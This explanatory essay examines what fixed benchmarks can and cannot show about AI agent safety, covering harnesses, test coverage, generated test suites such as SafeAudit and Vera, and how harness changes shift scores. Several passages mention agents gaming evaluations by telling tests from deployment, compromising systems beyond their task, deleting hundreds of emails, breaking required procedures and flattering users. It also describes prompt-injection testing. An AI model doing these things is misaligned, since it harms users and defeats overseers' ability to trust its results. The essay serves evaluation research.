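# What Fixed Benchmarks Can and Cannot Show About the Safety of AI Agents

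## What would it mean to certify that an AI agent is safe?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by making tool calls, each a single action outside the conversation, such as a mailbox search, a database lookup or a bank transfer. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a request with text, an agent acts on the request and uses the result of each action to choose the next, often with nobody watching. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with rules for grading the results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that a developer choosing a model to build on may compare the candidates on a single safety score.

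Certifying an agent as safe means justifying a claim about how it will behave in use, including in situations nobody has tested. A good benchmark score can help justify that claim, but only alongside several other assumptions that are hard to establish for agents.

### How an agent carries out a task

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness or scaffold, supplies its prompts, tools, memory and permissions. The harness gives the model the request and a list of tools, and the model writes a tool call. The harness checks the call against the model's permissions, executes it and returns the result. The model reads the result, then either writes another call or stops.

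*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, two of which limit what the agent does. The sandbox fixes which files, networks and processes the agent can reach, and the permission model sorts actions into those that run automatically, those that need a person's approval and those that the harness forbids. The two can fail separately. For example, an agent in a sound sandbox can still send money without authority. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a joint document of the US standards institute and two US security agencies, similarly defines an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools. It includes unauthorized financial transactions among its examples of an agent escaping its operator's control.

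Because an agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its harness, testing an agent always means testing the two together, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An execution chain is the full sequence of model decisions, tool calls and tool results in one run.

An office agent might read a company's email, look up its invoices and make its payments. Finance departments are concerned about such agents. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, says the main danger is an AI's authority to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments, more than any tendency to make things up.

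The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the March invoice from a supplier, Harrow Paper. Harrow Paper left its parent company in February and opened its own bank account. The supplier record has the new account number, but older emails still show the parent's. Here are two runs of the same request.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches email for the March invoice and finds number 2041, for $4,180 | Same as Run A |
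| 2 | Opens invoice 2041 in the records: unpaid, and the amount matches | Same as Run A |
| 3 | Opens the supplier record and finds the new account | Searches email for Harrow's bank details and finds the old account in a January message |
| 4 | Pays $4,180 to Harrow Paper | Pays $4,180 to the former parent company |
| 5 | Reports that it has paid invoice 2041 | Reports that it has paid invoice 2041 |

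The request, the mailbox and the software are identical in both runs. A model's output varies from run to run, and at step 3 the model could choose between two actions that looked sensible. Run B is a variant of Run A, meaning an execution chain that differs from the tested one because of chance, wording, tool results, harness or an attacker. Chance caused the difference here, but a request that mentioned "the usual account", or an update to the email search tool, might have had the same effect.

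Nothing in the agent's language shows the mistake. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, use a nearly identical case, a transfer to a stale or ambiguous account number, to explain that a filter on an agent's text cannot stop such harm because the harm lies in one parameter of one tool call. They also observe that a chain of steps can go wrong at different points. The agent may resolve an ambiguous lookup without saying so, act on an outdated value, or skip the check that an action took effect.

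### What a score has to assume

A fixed benchmark is a set of test tasks and grading rules that stays the same from one evaluation to the next. Suppose the office agent passes every task in a fixed benchmark of 200 office jobs, some of them payments. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, has evaluators state the claim explicitly before they ask what evidence supports it. A reader could take the perfect score to support any of these:

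1. The agent passed these tests.
2. The agent will usually behave well in use.
3. The agent will not cause serious harm in use.

Even the claim that an agent passed depends on the grader. A grader that reads only the final message would pass Run B. Anthropic's guide therefore distinguishes what the agent reports from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment (here, whose account holds the money). Graders can also mark correct work as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks. A researcher at Anthropic then found rigid grading, ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines five widely used agent benchmark configurations and finds that nobody has assessed the grading step for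 any of them in a way that would allow the score to be corrected. Outsiders often cannot examine a product's internal safety results at all. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the suppliers of 25 out of 30 deployed agents disclose none.

Concluding that an agent will usually behave well because it passed its tests requires assuming that the tests are representative. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the population. Real use differs from the benchmark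 even more than that population does. If every supplier in the 200 test tasks has a single account number, the agent never has a chance to choose the wrong one, and no statistical analysis of those tasks will reveal that it might. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can produce the same score repeatedly while systematically under-covering what it should measure.

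Certification also requires enough runs to catch rare failures. If the agent drifts into Run B one time in twenty, a single trial of the Harrow task will miss it 95% of the time, and five trials will miss it 77% of the time. Many evaluations run fewer than five. *Safety, or Just Capability?* ran each model once per benchmark and acknowledges this as a limitation.

The system in use has to be the one that was tested, and keeping the same model is not enough to ensure this. Gertler and colleagues describe harnesses that change between releases, between runs and, where agents edit their own tools and settings, within a run. They cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how readily its models compromised computer systems outside their assigned task. The measured propensity could fall more than 100-fold when a production harness and system prompt replaced the research set-up. The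 production system was safer in that case, but other changes could make an agent less safe, and OpenAI's figure comes from one evaluation.

The last premise for a claim about usual behaviour is that neither developers nor models react to the test. Developers who know which benchmark counts may tune their agents to it, so the score loses some of its meaning, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Models can react too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

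"Will not cause serious harm" is a much stronger claim than "will usually behave well". Suppose the agent misdirects one payment in a thousand, independently each time, and the company makes 2,000 payments a month. The agent is right 99.9% of the time, which most people would count as usually behaving well, but the chance of a month without a misdirected payment is 0.999 to the power 2,000, or about 14%. The premise that the agent has been tested in enough runs is therefore much harder to meet when failures are rare, and a few hundred tests fall far short.

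Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. A pass rate doesn't reflect how bad a failure is, so paying $4,180 to a company that will return it and paying $400,000 to a fraudster who has vanished each count as one failed task. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm.

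The claim about serious harm is also justified only if there is no adversary or the tests already account for one. An agent's average result on ordinary office traffic is weak evidence of how it will behave when a fraudster can email it. The agent has to read incoming email to do its job, and text in an email can influence its next tool calls.

### Three separate ways to be wrong

When these premises fail, it is usually because some chains were not tested, the measure became a target for optimization, or an opponent chose the chain. Each problem can occur without the others, so fixing one does not fix the rest.

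Suppose the office agent runs on a closed network where only trusted staff can write to it, and is tested on tasks its developer has never seen. Nobody is attacking the agent and the developer cannot train it to the test, but Run B can still happen if none of the tests produced it. Suppose the Harrow case and a thousand others like it are then added to the benchmark, and the developer trains the agent until it passes them all. The benchmark now covers much more, but the agent may have passed by learning something about those cases, such as the format of their supplier records, that does not carry over to a real office. If the thousand cases are instead kept secret and the agent is connected to the outside world, the score is a fair estimate for traffic like the test cases, but not for what a fraudster sends. He can try a hundred versions of a message about changed bank details, and he needs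 only one to work.

Testing every possible chain would address all of these problems, but Chen and colleagues note that the space of possible unsafe interactions has no bound. In practice, evaluators add other kinds of evidence, such as red-teaming, in which people or software deliberately search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. The general evaluation guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, does not cover red-teaming. It also excludes agent evaluations, because agents bring extra problems of reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration. Residual risk is the probability and severity of the failures that remain after testing, red-teaming and repairs. A safety certificate is essentially a statement about this risk, which a benchmark score does not measure because it only counts past passes.

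### What fixed benchmarks are good for

Fixed benchmarks are still useful, and for some purposes, such as comparing models, it helps that they are fixed. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs 14 models on identical harness code, with no prompt or retry rule written for any particular model, so that differences in score do not come from differences in the harness. It avoids commercial harnesses because they change between releases, which would make the results impossible to reproduce later. The drawback is that the customer will be using one of those commercial harnesses.

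A comparison also holds only for the behaviour that the benchmark measures. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. The benchmarks cover different behaviours, including recognising unsafe behaviour in stored records and complying with harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one safety benchmark, accepts that a composite score may still rank models by overall safety, but not that it can support claims about a single component. A company may therefore be unable to learn from an overall score whether its agent checks account numbers.

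Regression testing, which means checking that a change has not broken something that used to work, is a less demanding use of a benchmark. The tasks don't have to represent the world, as long as they stay the same while the agent changes. Anthropic recommends that such a suite have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop is a warning, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. After Run B, the company can add the Harrow request to its suite and run it several times whenever someone changes the prompt, the model or the email tool.

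Benchmarks are also an efficient way to find known kinds of fault. Automated tests can run on every change to the software without touching a real customer or bank account, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes them as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. If the grader was right, a failure in one of these tests is solid evidence that the agent can make that mistake. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a similar point about dangerous capabilities, that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A suite that includes the Harrow case will probably catch that mistake if it returns often enough, but somebody has to suffer the mistake or think of it before the case can be added.

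## Why do test suites cover only the paths their authors expected?

A test suite contains only the cases someone thought to include. Programmers have long measured this limit with code coverage, the share of a program that the tests exercise. They can do this because they can read the program and list its parts. But an agent makes its important choices inside a model, where nobody can make such a list.

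### Coverage in ordinary software

Suppose the company from the Harrow Paper example pays its invoices with a conventional program instead of an agent. The program makes two decisions before each payment:

1. If the supplier has changed banks, load the new account number.
2. If the invoice is in a foreign currency, reload the supplier's details from an archive.

The archive still holds the old account numbers. When both conditions are true, the program overwrites the new number with the old one and sends the money to the wrong place.

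The testers try two invoices, a domestic one from a supplier that has changed banks and a foreign one from a supplier that hasn't. Both payments arrive. Statement coverage, the share of lines that ran at least once, is 100%. Branch coverage, the share of decision outcomes that occurred, is also 100%, because each condition was true once and false once. Path coverage, the share of complete routes through the program that ran, is only 50%. Two of the four combinations were never tested, and one of them contains the bug.

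Path coverage is the strictest of these measures, and it soon becomes impractical. Twenty independent yes/no decisions produce 2^20 paths, about a million, and a loop can make the number unlimited. Even full path coverage wouldn't prove the program correct, since a path can work for one input and fail for another. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Testers can still use coverage to find the parts of a program they have never tested.

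### Where an agent branches

A harness runs the same short loop of code for every tool call. Run A, in which the agent paid Harrow Paper correctly, executes most of that loop. Run B, in which the agent paid the former parent company, can execute the same lines with a different tool name and account number, and so add nothing to code coverage.

The two runs diverged inside the model. The model's code is no help either, because it does much the same arithmetic whatever the input, and the behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. For smaller neural networks, researchers have measured the share of neurons that a test suite activates. According to *RACC* (2026), counting neurons this way takes too much computation to be practical at this scale. The paper instead proposes measuring coverage over selected directions in a language model's internal representations. A tester still could not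 tell from this measure whether the suite ever presented the agent with an out-of-date bank account.

Some of the branching happens in readable code, where the harness responds to the model's output, but developers test even this code thinly. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that existing tests fully covered 63 of 165 such branches for handling tool actions. Among the branches that control how agents are orchestrated, tests fully covered 14 of 98 and missed 62 entirely. Coverage was better where testers could easily define and control the inputs.

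Developers have no accepted substitute for the conventional measures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that these measures leave out the choice of tools, the use of memory and changes to the environment, among other things. It describes practitioners improvising by sampling past runs, grouping similar user queries, or setting a failure rate they are willing to accept.

Researchers have proposed new coverage measures, but these can miss paths, as the Harrow example shows. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a system as a graph, with links from each agent to the tools it may use, the tools it may not use and the agents it can delegate to. Testers count how many agents and links their tests have exercised. If the office agent has only the four tools that appear in Run A, that run alone covers every permitted tool link, even though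 Run B remains untested.

*AgentAssay* (2026) takes the geometric mean of five coverage scores, so a zero on any one of them makes the total zero. One of the five is the number of models tested divided by the number of models the agent is meant to support. A company that plans to use only one model, and tests it, scores 100% on this measure. Measures like these make good checklists, but they can only show how much of an already written list has been tested.

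### Counting the chains

An agent that has 12 tools and calls one at each of 8 steps can produce 12^8 (429,981,696) different sequences of calls. At one run per minute, one machine would need 818 years to try them all. A thousand machines would need about ten months, so a well-funded developer could in principle do it.

Testing every chain becomes impractical once the tools' arguments are counted. If each tool accepted only ten different arguments, there would be 120^8 chains, or about 4.3 × 10^16, and the thousand machines would need about 80 million years. Real arguments include account numbers, amounts and free text, and the contents of the mailbox change every day. The tester also can't make the agent follow a particular chain, because the tester chooses only the request and the starting state, and the agent chooses the rest.

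A sensible reply is that almost none of these chains matter. No agent will open the calendar eight times to pay an invoice, and it makes no difference to Harrow Paper whether the agent reads the invoice or the supplier record first. On this view, the tests need to cover most real use, and a few dozen chains may account for nearly all of it. Testers of ordinary software reason the same way when they divide inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and try one or two from each.

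The reply is right that 430 million is not a measure of risk, but to group chains into classes, a tester has to know which differences are harmless. Both runs of the Harrow task fit the description "looks up the bank details, then pays", so a tester could reasonably have put them in one class. The important difference is whether the account number came from the current supplier record, and people tend to think of that after a payment has gone to the wrong account.

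Tests can also cover most of an agent's use and still miss most of its failures. Suppose the tested chains handle 95% of the company's 2,000 monthly payments and misdirect one payment in 10,000, while the untested chains misdirect one in 100. On average, the 1,900 payments on tested chains then produce 0.19 misdirected payments a month, and the 100 on untested chains produce 1. The tests cover 95% of the use but only about 16% of the failures. These numbers are invented, but testing does tend to raise the untested chains' share of the remaining failures, because developers fix the failures that tests reveal.

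Developers can learn from real usage data which chains are common. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started with more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants and grouped similar ones. They examined the 250 largest groups and based 100 test tasks on the 233 that were coherent. Tasks chosen this way are a much better basis for claims about how an agent usually behaves than tasks a researcher imagines. But this method excludes rare requests by design, so it provides little support for claims about serious harm.

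### The risks that authors choose to test

A test needs a grading rule, and its author can't write one without describing the failure. Yu and colleagues show that this requirement strongly shapes safety benchmarks. They sorted the 210 benchmarks in their review by whether people are aware of the risk and how well they understand it.

| Category | What the benchmarks test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts for getting past a model's safety training | 170 |
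| Known unknowns | New forms of a risk that people already anticipate, for example by mutating prompts automatically | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems well documented in other research that seldom reach safety tests, such as data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

Of the benchmarks, 81% test only risks that their authors defined in advance, 89% use fixed data, and 68% consist of single exchanges with a model, which cannot include a chain of tool calls. Yu and colleagues recommend that a benchmark state which risks it covers and which it excludes, but they found only 72 that did so explicitly. Benchmarks commonly rely on pass/fail proportions, which make this omission easy to overlook because a score of 98% looks the same whether the suite contains two kinds of failure or two hundred.

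The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and call their counts indicative. Many of the 210 benchmarks test chatbots, so the proportions may differ for agent benchmarks alone. But the review lists tool use and multi-step reasoning among the areas that remain largely unexplored. It also gives examples of research that left room for results nobody had specified and found something unexpected. In one study, language models wrote the tests, and in another, researchers put several agents together and observed herding.

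### SafeAudit, an attempt to measure what is missing

To say how much a benchmark misses, one would like a list of all the failures it could have included. No such list exists. Chen and colleagues get round this with a system called SafeAudit, which generates new cases and then asks whether the lessons of the existing benchmark would have been enough to make the agent safe in them. It works as follows:

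1. A language model receives a description of an environment, such as an email system with its tools. It lists plausible workflows, including some with three tool calls and some with four or five, and for each one a point where the workflow could go wrong.
2. The model turns these into specific requests, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent. In one example, the user asks the agent to forward the third-quarter financials to "the billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent picks whichever comes first.
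3. A language model converts each case in the existing benchmark into a safety rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". An algorithm selects a small set of rules that covers the benchmark's cases, and people remove the duplicates. For one email environment this left 12 rules.
4. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. After each addition they rerun the generated cases that are still unsafe, and a judge model decides which have become safe.

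The result is the uncovered rate:

uncovered rate = generated cases still unsafe after the last rule ÷ all generated cases

The rules are constructed so that the agent is safe on every case in the original benchmark. If it still fails on a generated case, it needed a safeguard that the benchmark had not supplied. This tests novelty better than checking whether two cases look alike, because cases with very different wording may need the same safeguard.

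Chen and colleagues audited three benchmarks in four environments each, with 500 generated cases per environment. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the uncovered rate ranged from 12.8% in a financial environment to 78.0% in a general utilities environment. They then tested five stronger models in environments from one of the benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench.

| Environment | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B |
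|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 9.8% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 45.0% |
| Health | 13.4% | 17.6% | 33.4% | 36.8% | 39.8% |
| Bank | 6.6% | 10.8% | 19.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |

Newer models have replaced all five, and their rates may be lower. In one failure, a user asked the agent to reply to an invoice and include the payment link from the same email. The agent replied to the right invoice and carried out every step in the right order, but it copied the link from another, forwarded thread that could have come from a fraudster.

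In the email environment, Qwen3-32B's uncovered rate was more than four times GPT-5's on the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates to stronger safety training and a better ability to apply the rules to new situations. The uncovered rate therefore depends on both the agent and the benchmark, so neither 9.8% nor 45% is the share of dangers the benchmark misses.

The uncovered rate also depends on how the new cases are generated. With the same benchmark and the same GPT-4o-mini agent in the email environment, the rate was 31.8% when a model was simply prompted for unsafe cases, 40.0% with a rival method called SIRAJ, and 56.4% with SafeAudit. SafeAudit also instructs its generator to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, which should raise the rate. The cases were not sampled from real offices, so the 9.8% figure for GPT-5 is not the chance that a GPT-5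 agent will do something unsafe with a company's email.

The measured rates also depend on the model used as the judge. The one Chen and colleagues used is 91.5% accurate at telling safe from unsafe behaviour, and its 8.5% error rate is almost as large as GPT-5's uncovered rate for email. A case counts only if it looks unsafe at every stage, which should remove some false alarms. With GPT-4.1 as the judge instead, the email rate for GPT-4o-mini fell from 56.4% to 45.8%. SafeAudit still found more cases than plain prompting did, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual numbers.

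Chen and colleagues increased the number of generated cases from 10 to 100 in two environments, and the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off at a value that depended on the environment. They interpret this as broader coverage with diminishing returns, but a proportion like the uncovered rate usually settles down as the sample grows, even if every new case reveals a new kind of failure. One would have to count the distinct kinds of failure to tell whether new ones were running out. Chen and colleagues do not claim completeness, but they do show that an agent can have rules against everything in a benchmark and still fail often on plausible requests in the same environment with the same tools.

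### What the final result hides

Adding test cases helps little if the grader cannot detect the failure. If the office agent takes a supplier's account number from an old email and the supplier has never changed banks, the payment arrives and the test passes. The same shortcut sends Harrow Paper's money to its former parent. A grader that checks only who received the money will catch the shortcut only when the old number is wrong. A grader that checks the whole chain of steps could catch it with any supplier, so each test would reveal more.

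ShellBench gives some idea of how often a correct result comes with a safety failure. Its tasks put the agent in a workspace of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and other files, some of them out of date. Ninety of the 100 tasks have written grading criteria, 340 for correctness and 381 for safety. *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in the November results, 9.9% of the runs that met the correctness requirements failed on safety (2,589 of 26,151). For the December results, which cover 19 models, Koc and colleagues report a rate of 11.2% (4,560 of 40,871). The rate ranged from 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

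In 340 of 846 attempts at a task to sort out freight charges, the agent failed a criterion against recommending a duplicate payment, using a wrong or inflated total, or including June charges in a payment for May. No money moved, and the criteria don't measure how bad each failure would be. Some criteria also count an omission as a failure, such as a plan for the day that leaves out arranging a child's pickup from school.

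The judge is a weak point here too. When people regraded a sample of its decisions, they upheld only 10 of 17 safety failures, which suggests that the 11.2% includes many false alarms. They also found 3 failures among the judge's 84 safety passes. Passes are far more common than failures, so even a small error rate among them could mean that the judge missed many real failures. The sample is too small to show whether the judge overcounts or undercounts failures overall.

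For 86 of the 90 ShellBench tasks with written criteria, the judge grades the final state of the workspace, so the scores mostly don't show how agents got to their results. The 11.2% therefore consists of failures visible in what the agent left behind, such as a note that recommends paying an invoice twice. An agent that opened a colleague's salary file on its way to a good answer might lose no marks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) treat respect for access boundaries as a separate risk in their joint tests of data leakage, which use ordinary requests with no attacker.

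Checking more of the final state helps catch side effects. *OSGuard* (2026) takes existing computer tasks and adds conditions that the agent must preserve. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history. The original grader passes the agent if the YouTube entries are gone, even if the agent has wiped the entire browser history. *OSGuard* adds entries from other sites and fails the agent if they disappear, but somebody still had to think of protecting those entries.

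Graders that examine an agent's steps find many more problems than graders that check only the end state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct end state by breaking the required procedure. It counts a success only if the run also passes six checks, four on procedure and two on the interaction with the user. About 27% of GPT-5's successes failed at least one check. For a Mistral model, the figures were 76% on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025, in which web agents violated the policy they had been given in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

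However, some rule violations are not dangerous. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for violations in customer-service runs that had a perfect outcome score. In 128 of 140 runs by a Claude model, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. In others, it correctly added $248 and $259 but did not use the calculator. A company might want to know about both habits, but neither is as serious as a misdirected payment. The share of successes counted as corrupt depends heavily on which rules the evaluator includes.

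Reading chains reliably is also difficult. *ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) tested how well models could classify 1,000 complete agent runs, about half of them unsafe. The best model, GPT-5.4, which has since been superseded, caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs, but 31.5% of the runs it flagged were safe. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of error, was 76.7%. It correctly identified where the risk had entered an unsafe run only 33.6% of the time. The runs were synthetic, and some contained a danger planted several turns before it took effect. Human reviewers would also find those runs hard to follow.

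### Can a generator think of what its authors did not?

When people can't write enough test cases by hand, software can generate more by combining the components of a case. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Vera. A language model read about 800 research papers and sorted what it found into 124 risks, 77 ways of attacking an agent and 30 environments, such as email, payments or code hosting. Taking one item from each list gives 286,440 combinations.

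Many combinations of risk, attack and environment make no sense, so Vera tries ten environments for each pair of risk and attack, then drops the incompatible and duplicate results. That left 39,078 candidate goals, from which Feng and colleagues kept 1,600 executable cases. Each case consists of a specific violation, a starting state and a program that checks whether the violation occurred. For example, combining data leakage, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads) and code hosting might produce a case in which the agent exposes passwords stored in a code repository.

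Vera also accounts for the tester's inability to dictate the target agent's chain of actions. A second agent runs the test for up to ten turns and changes its approach if the target refuses or uses an unexpected tool. The checking program looks first at the final state of the environment, then at the tool calls, and relies on the target's own words only if those words are the violation. When the testing agent could both write the user's messages and alter tool results, it achieved its goal in 93.9% of runs on average across four agent frameworks. That rate measures the success of a persistent attacker with a chosen goal and is very little guide to how agents behave in ordinary use.

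Vera can test combinations that no researcher would have written, but it cannot test for a kind of failure missing from its lists. It adds a new category only when at least five papers or attack scenarios support it, so the first company to suffer a new kind of failure will find no test for it. Each checking program also looks for only one violation. If the testing agent reports that it failed to produce that violation, Vera records a failed attack without running the checker, so other harm done along the way can go unnoticed.

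Generated suites thus move the problem from the test cases to the generator, which is still progress. Vera's lists are short enough for a person to read and criticise, and adding one risk to them can produce dozens of new cases. SafeAudit's limits are harder to inspect because they depend on a prompt, a few examples and whatever the language model happens to generate.

The two generators also miss different kinds of cases. Every adversarial case in Vera combines a risk with an attack method, and Run B involved no attack. SafeAudit looks for ambiguous and out-of-date information in everyday requests, so it might well have produced a case like Harrow Paper's. But SafeAudit's cases did not have the highest uncovered rate in every setting. In the general utilities environment, with Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, the rate was 34.6% for SafeAudit and 50.0% for SIRAJ. Developers with the resources have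 good reason to use several generators built on different ideas.

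## Does a safety result survive a change of harness, tools or wording?

Even a test suite that contains the right cases tests only one set-up. The company may later change the harness, replace the email search tool or reword the standing instructions without changing the model. Such changes often have little effect on the safety result, but sometimes the effect is large, and the same change can improve one model's result and worsen another's.

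### Why the same model takes a different path

| What varies | How it changes the execution chain |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the software draws one at random. A different draw at step 3 turns Run A into Run B. |
| Arithmetic on the server | A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. Each order rounds slightly differently, which can tip a near-tie between two words. |
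| Wording | A reworded request is a different input, so the probabilities change. |
| Tool results | A search may time out, or return the same emails in a new order with an old account number at the top. |
| Memory | A long run can outgrow what the model can read at once. The harness then shortens the earlier material and may drop an instruction. |
| Harness | Different prompts, tools and permissions make some chains possible and rule out others. |
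| Updates | A new release can change the harness or a tool, and a provider can put a different model behind the same name. |

Developers can turn off random sampling by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so the software always picks the most likely next piece of text. The rounding differences remain, and some models, including GPT-5.2, do not offer the setting.

Scores can change even when the same test is repeated. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested one combination of model, harness and instructions twice, with 30 runs per task in a pilot and five in the main experiment. The tasks ranked in much the same order by score both times, but on 6 of the 40 tasks the average score differed by more than 0.3, where the maximum is 1. The paper also cites a case in which a harness compressed a long conversation, the safety instructions were lost, and the agent deleted hundreds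 of emails.

### A controlled comparison of harnesses

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much the harness matters when the model and the questions stay the same. Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a first account from February 2026, Gringras traces the idea to a joint exercise by government AI institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore. The three ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results because they extracted the answers differently and set different limits on output length.

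Six models answered 2,617 questions in each of four configurations:

1. **Direct.** The model answers in a single call, without a harness.
2. **Tool loop.** The model reasons, may use a calculator, a text search or a scratchpad, and reads the result, for up to five rounds. The usual name for this design is ReAct.
3. **Critic.** A second copy of the model reviews the answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once.
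4. **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer one part each, and a final call combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A third benchmark tests for sycophancy, or agreeing with users' opinions to please them. The fourth combines two sets of requests, XSTest and OR-Bench, to test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar. The tests produced 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112 after removing empty answers and other faulty records.

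Two of the three harnesses made almost no difference on average. The models gave safe answers to 75.9% of the questions when asked directly, 75.1% in the tool loop and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences are smaller than the 2 percentage points that Gringras had chosen in advance as the smallest change likely to affect a deployment decision. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, which is about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

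The choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. (The February account gave 0.4% and 19.3%.) A company is therefore likely to be misled more by choosing a benchmark carelessly than by choosing the wrong harness. But a particular harness can still do damage even if the choice of harness explains little of the variance. Most of the variance in yes/no outcomes comes from differences between individual answers, and the differences among the four averages above, including the 7-point drop, would account for only about 0.4% of the total.

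Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. Adding the critic lowered the score on the bias questions by about 7.6 points and raised it on the misconception questions by 4.1. Gringras could show that the change was within 2 points for only four of the 12 combinations of harness and benchmark.

The cancellation is most striking for sycophancy. This table gives the percentage of answers that did not defer to the user's opinion.

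| Model | Direct | Tool loop | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

Under map-reduce, Opus's sycophancy score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, but the average rose by only 0.4. The average alone would suggest that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

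An exploratory analysis suggests one reason for the split. When the sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus repeated such details on about half of the questions and Llama 4 on about a quarter. This is only a correlation, and Gringras does not claim to have found the cause.

### How much was only a change of format?

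Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When a model splits a multiple-choice question into parts for map-reduce, it usually leaves out the answer options, so the separate calls answer an open-ended question. The final call includes the options again, but only after much of the work is done. Map-reduce might therefore lower the score by changing the test, without making the model any less safe.

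Gringras tested how much the format matters by giving five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were higher by 19.6 points for sycophancy, 5.7 for misconceptions and 4.8 for bias. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge included as a control, they were 9.2 points lower. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus in multiple-choice form (57.1% to 42.1%) but lower in open-ended form (60.0% to 75.0%). Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, whereas another model graded the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effect of the format with the effect of the grader.

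In February, Gringras concluded that the harness effect was really a format effect. The revised paper of October 2026 is more cautious. In a follow-up on 200 questions, Gringras put the answer options back into the separate calls. This recovered 91% of the map-reduce loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The format therefore seems to explain most of the loss in three of the five models. This is uncertain, because restoring the options also changed each call's instructions.

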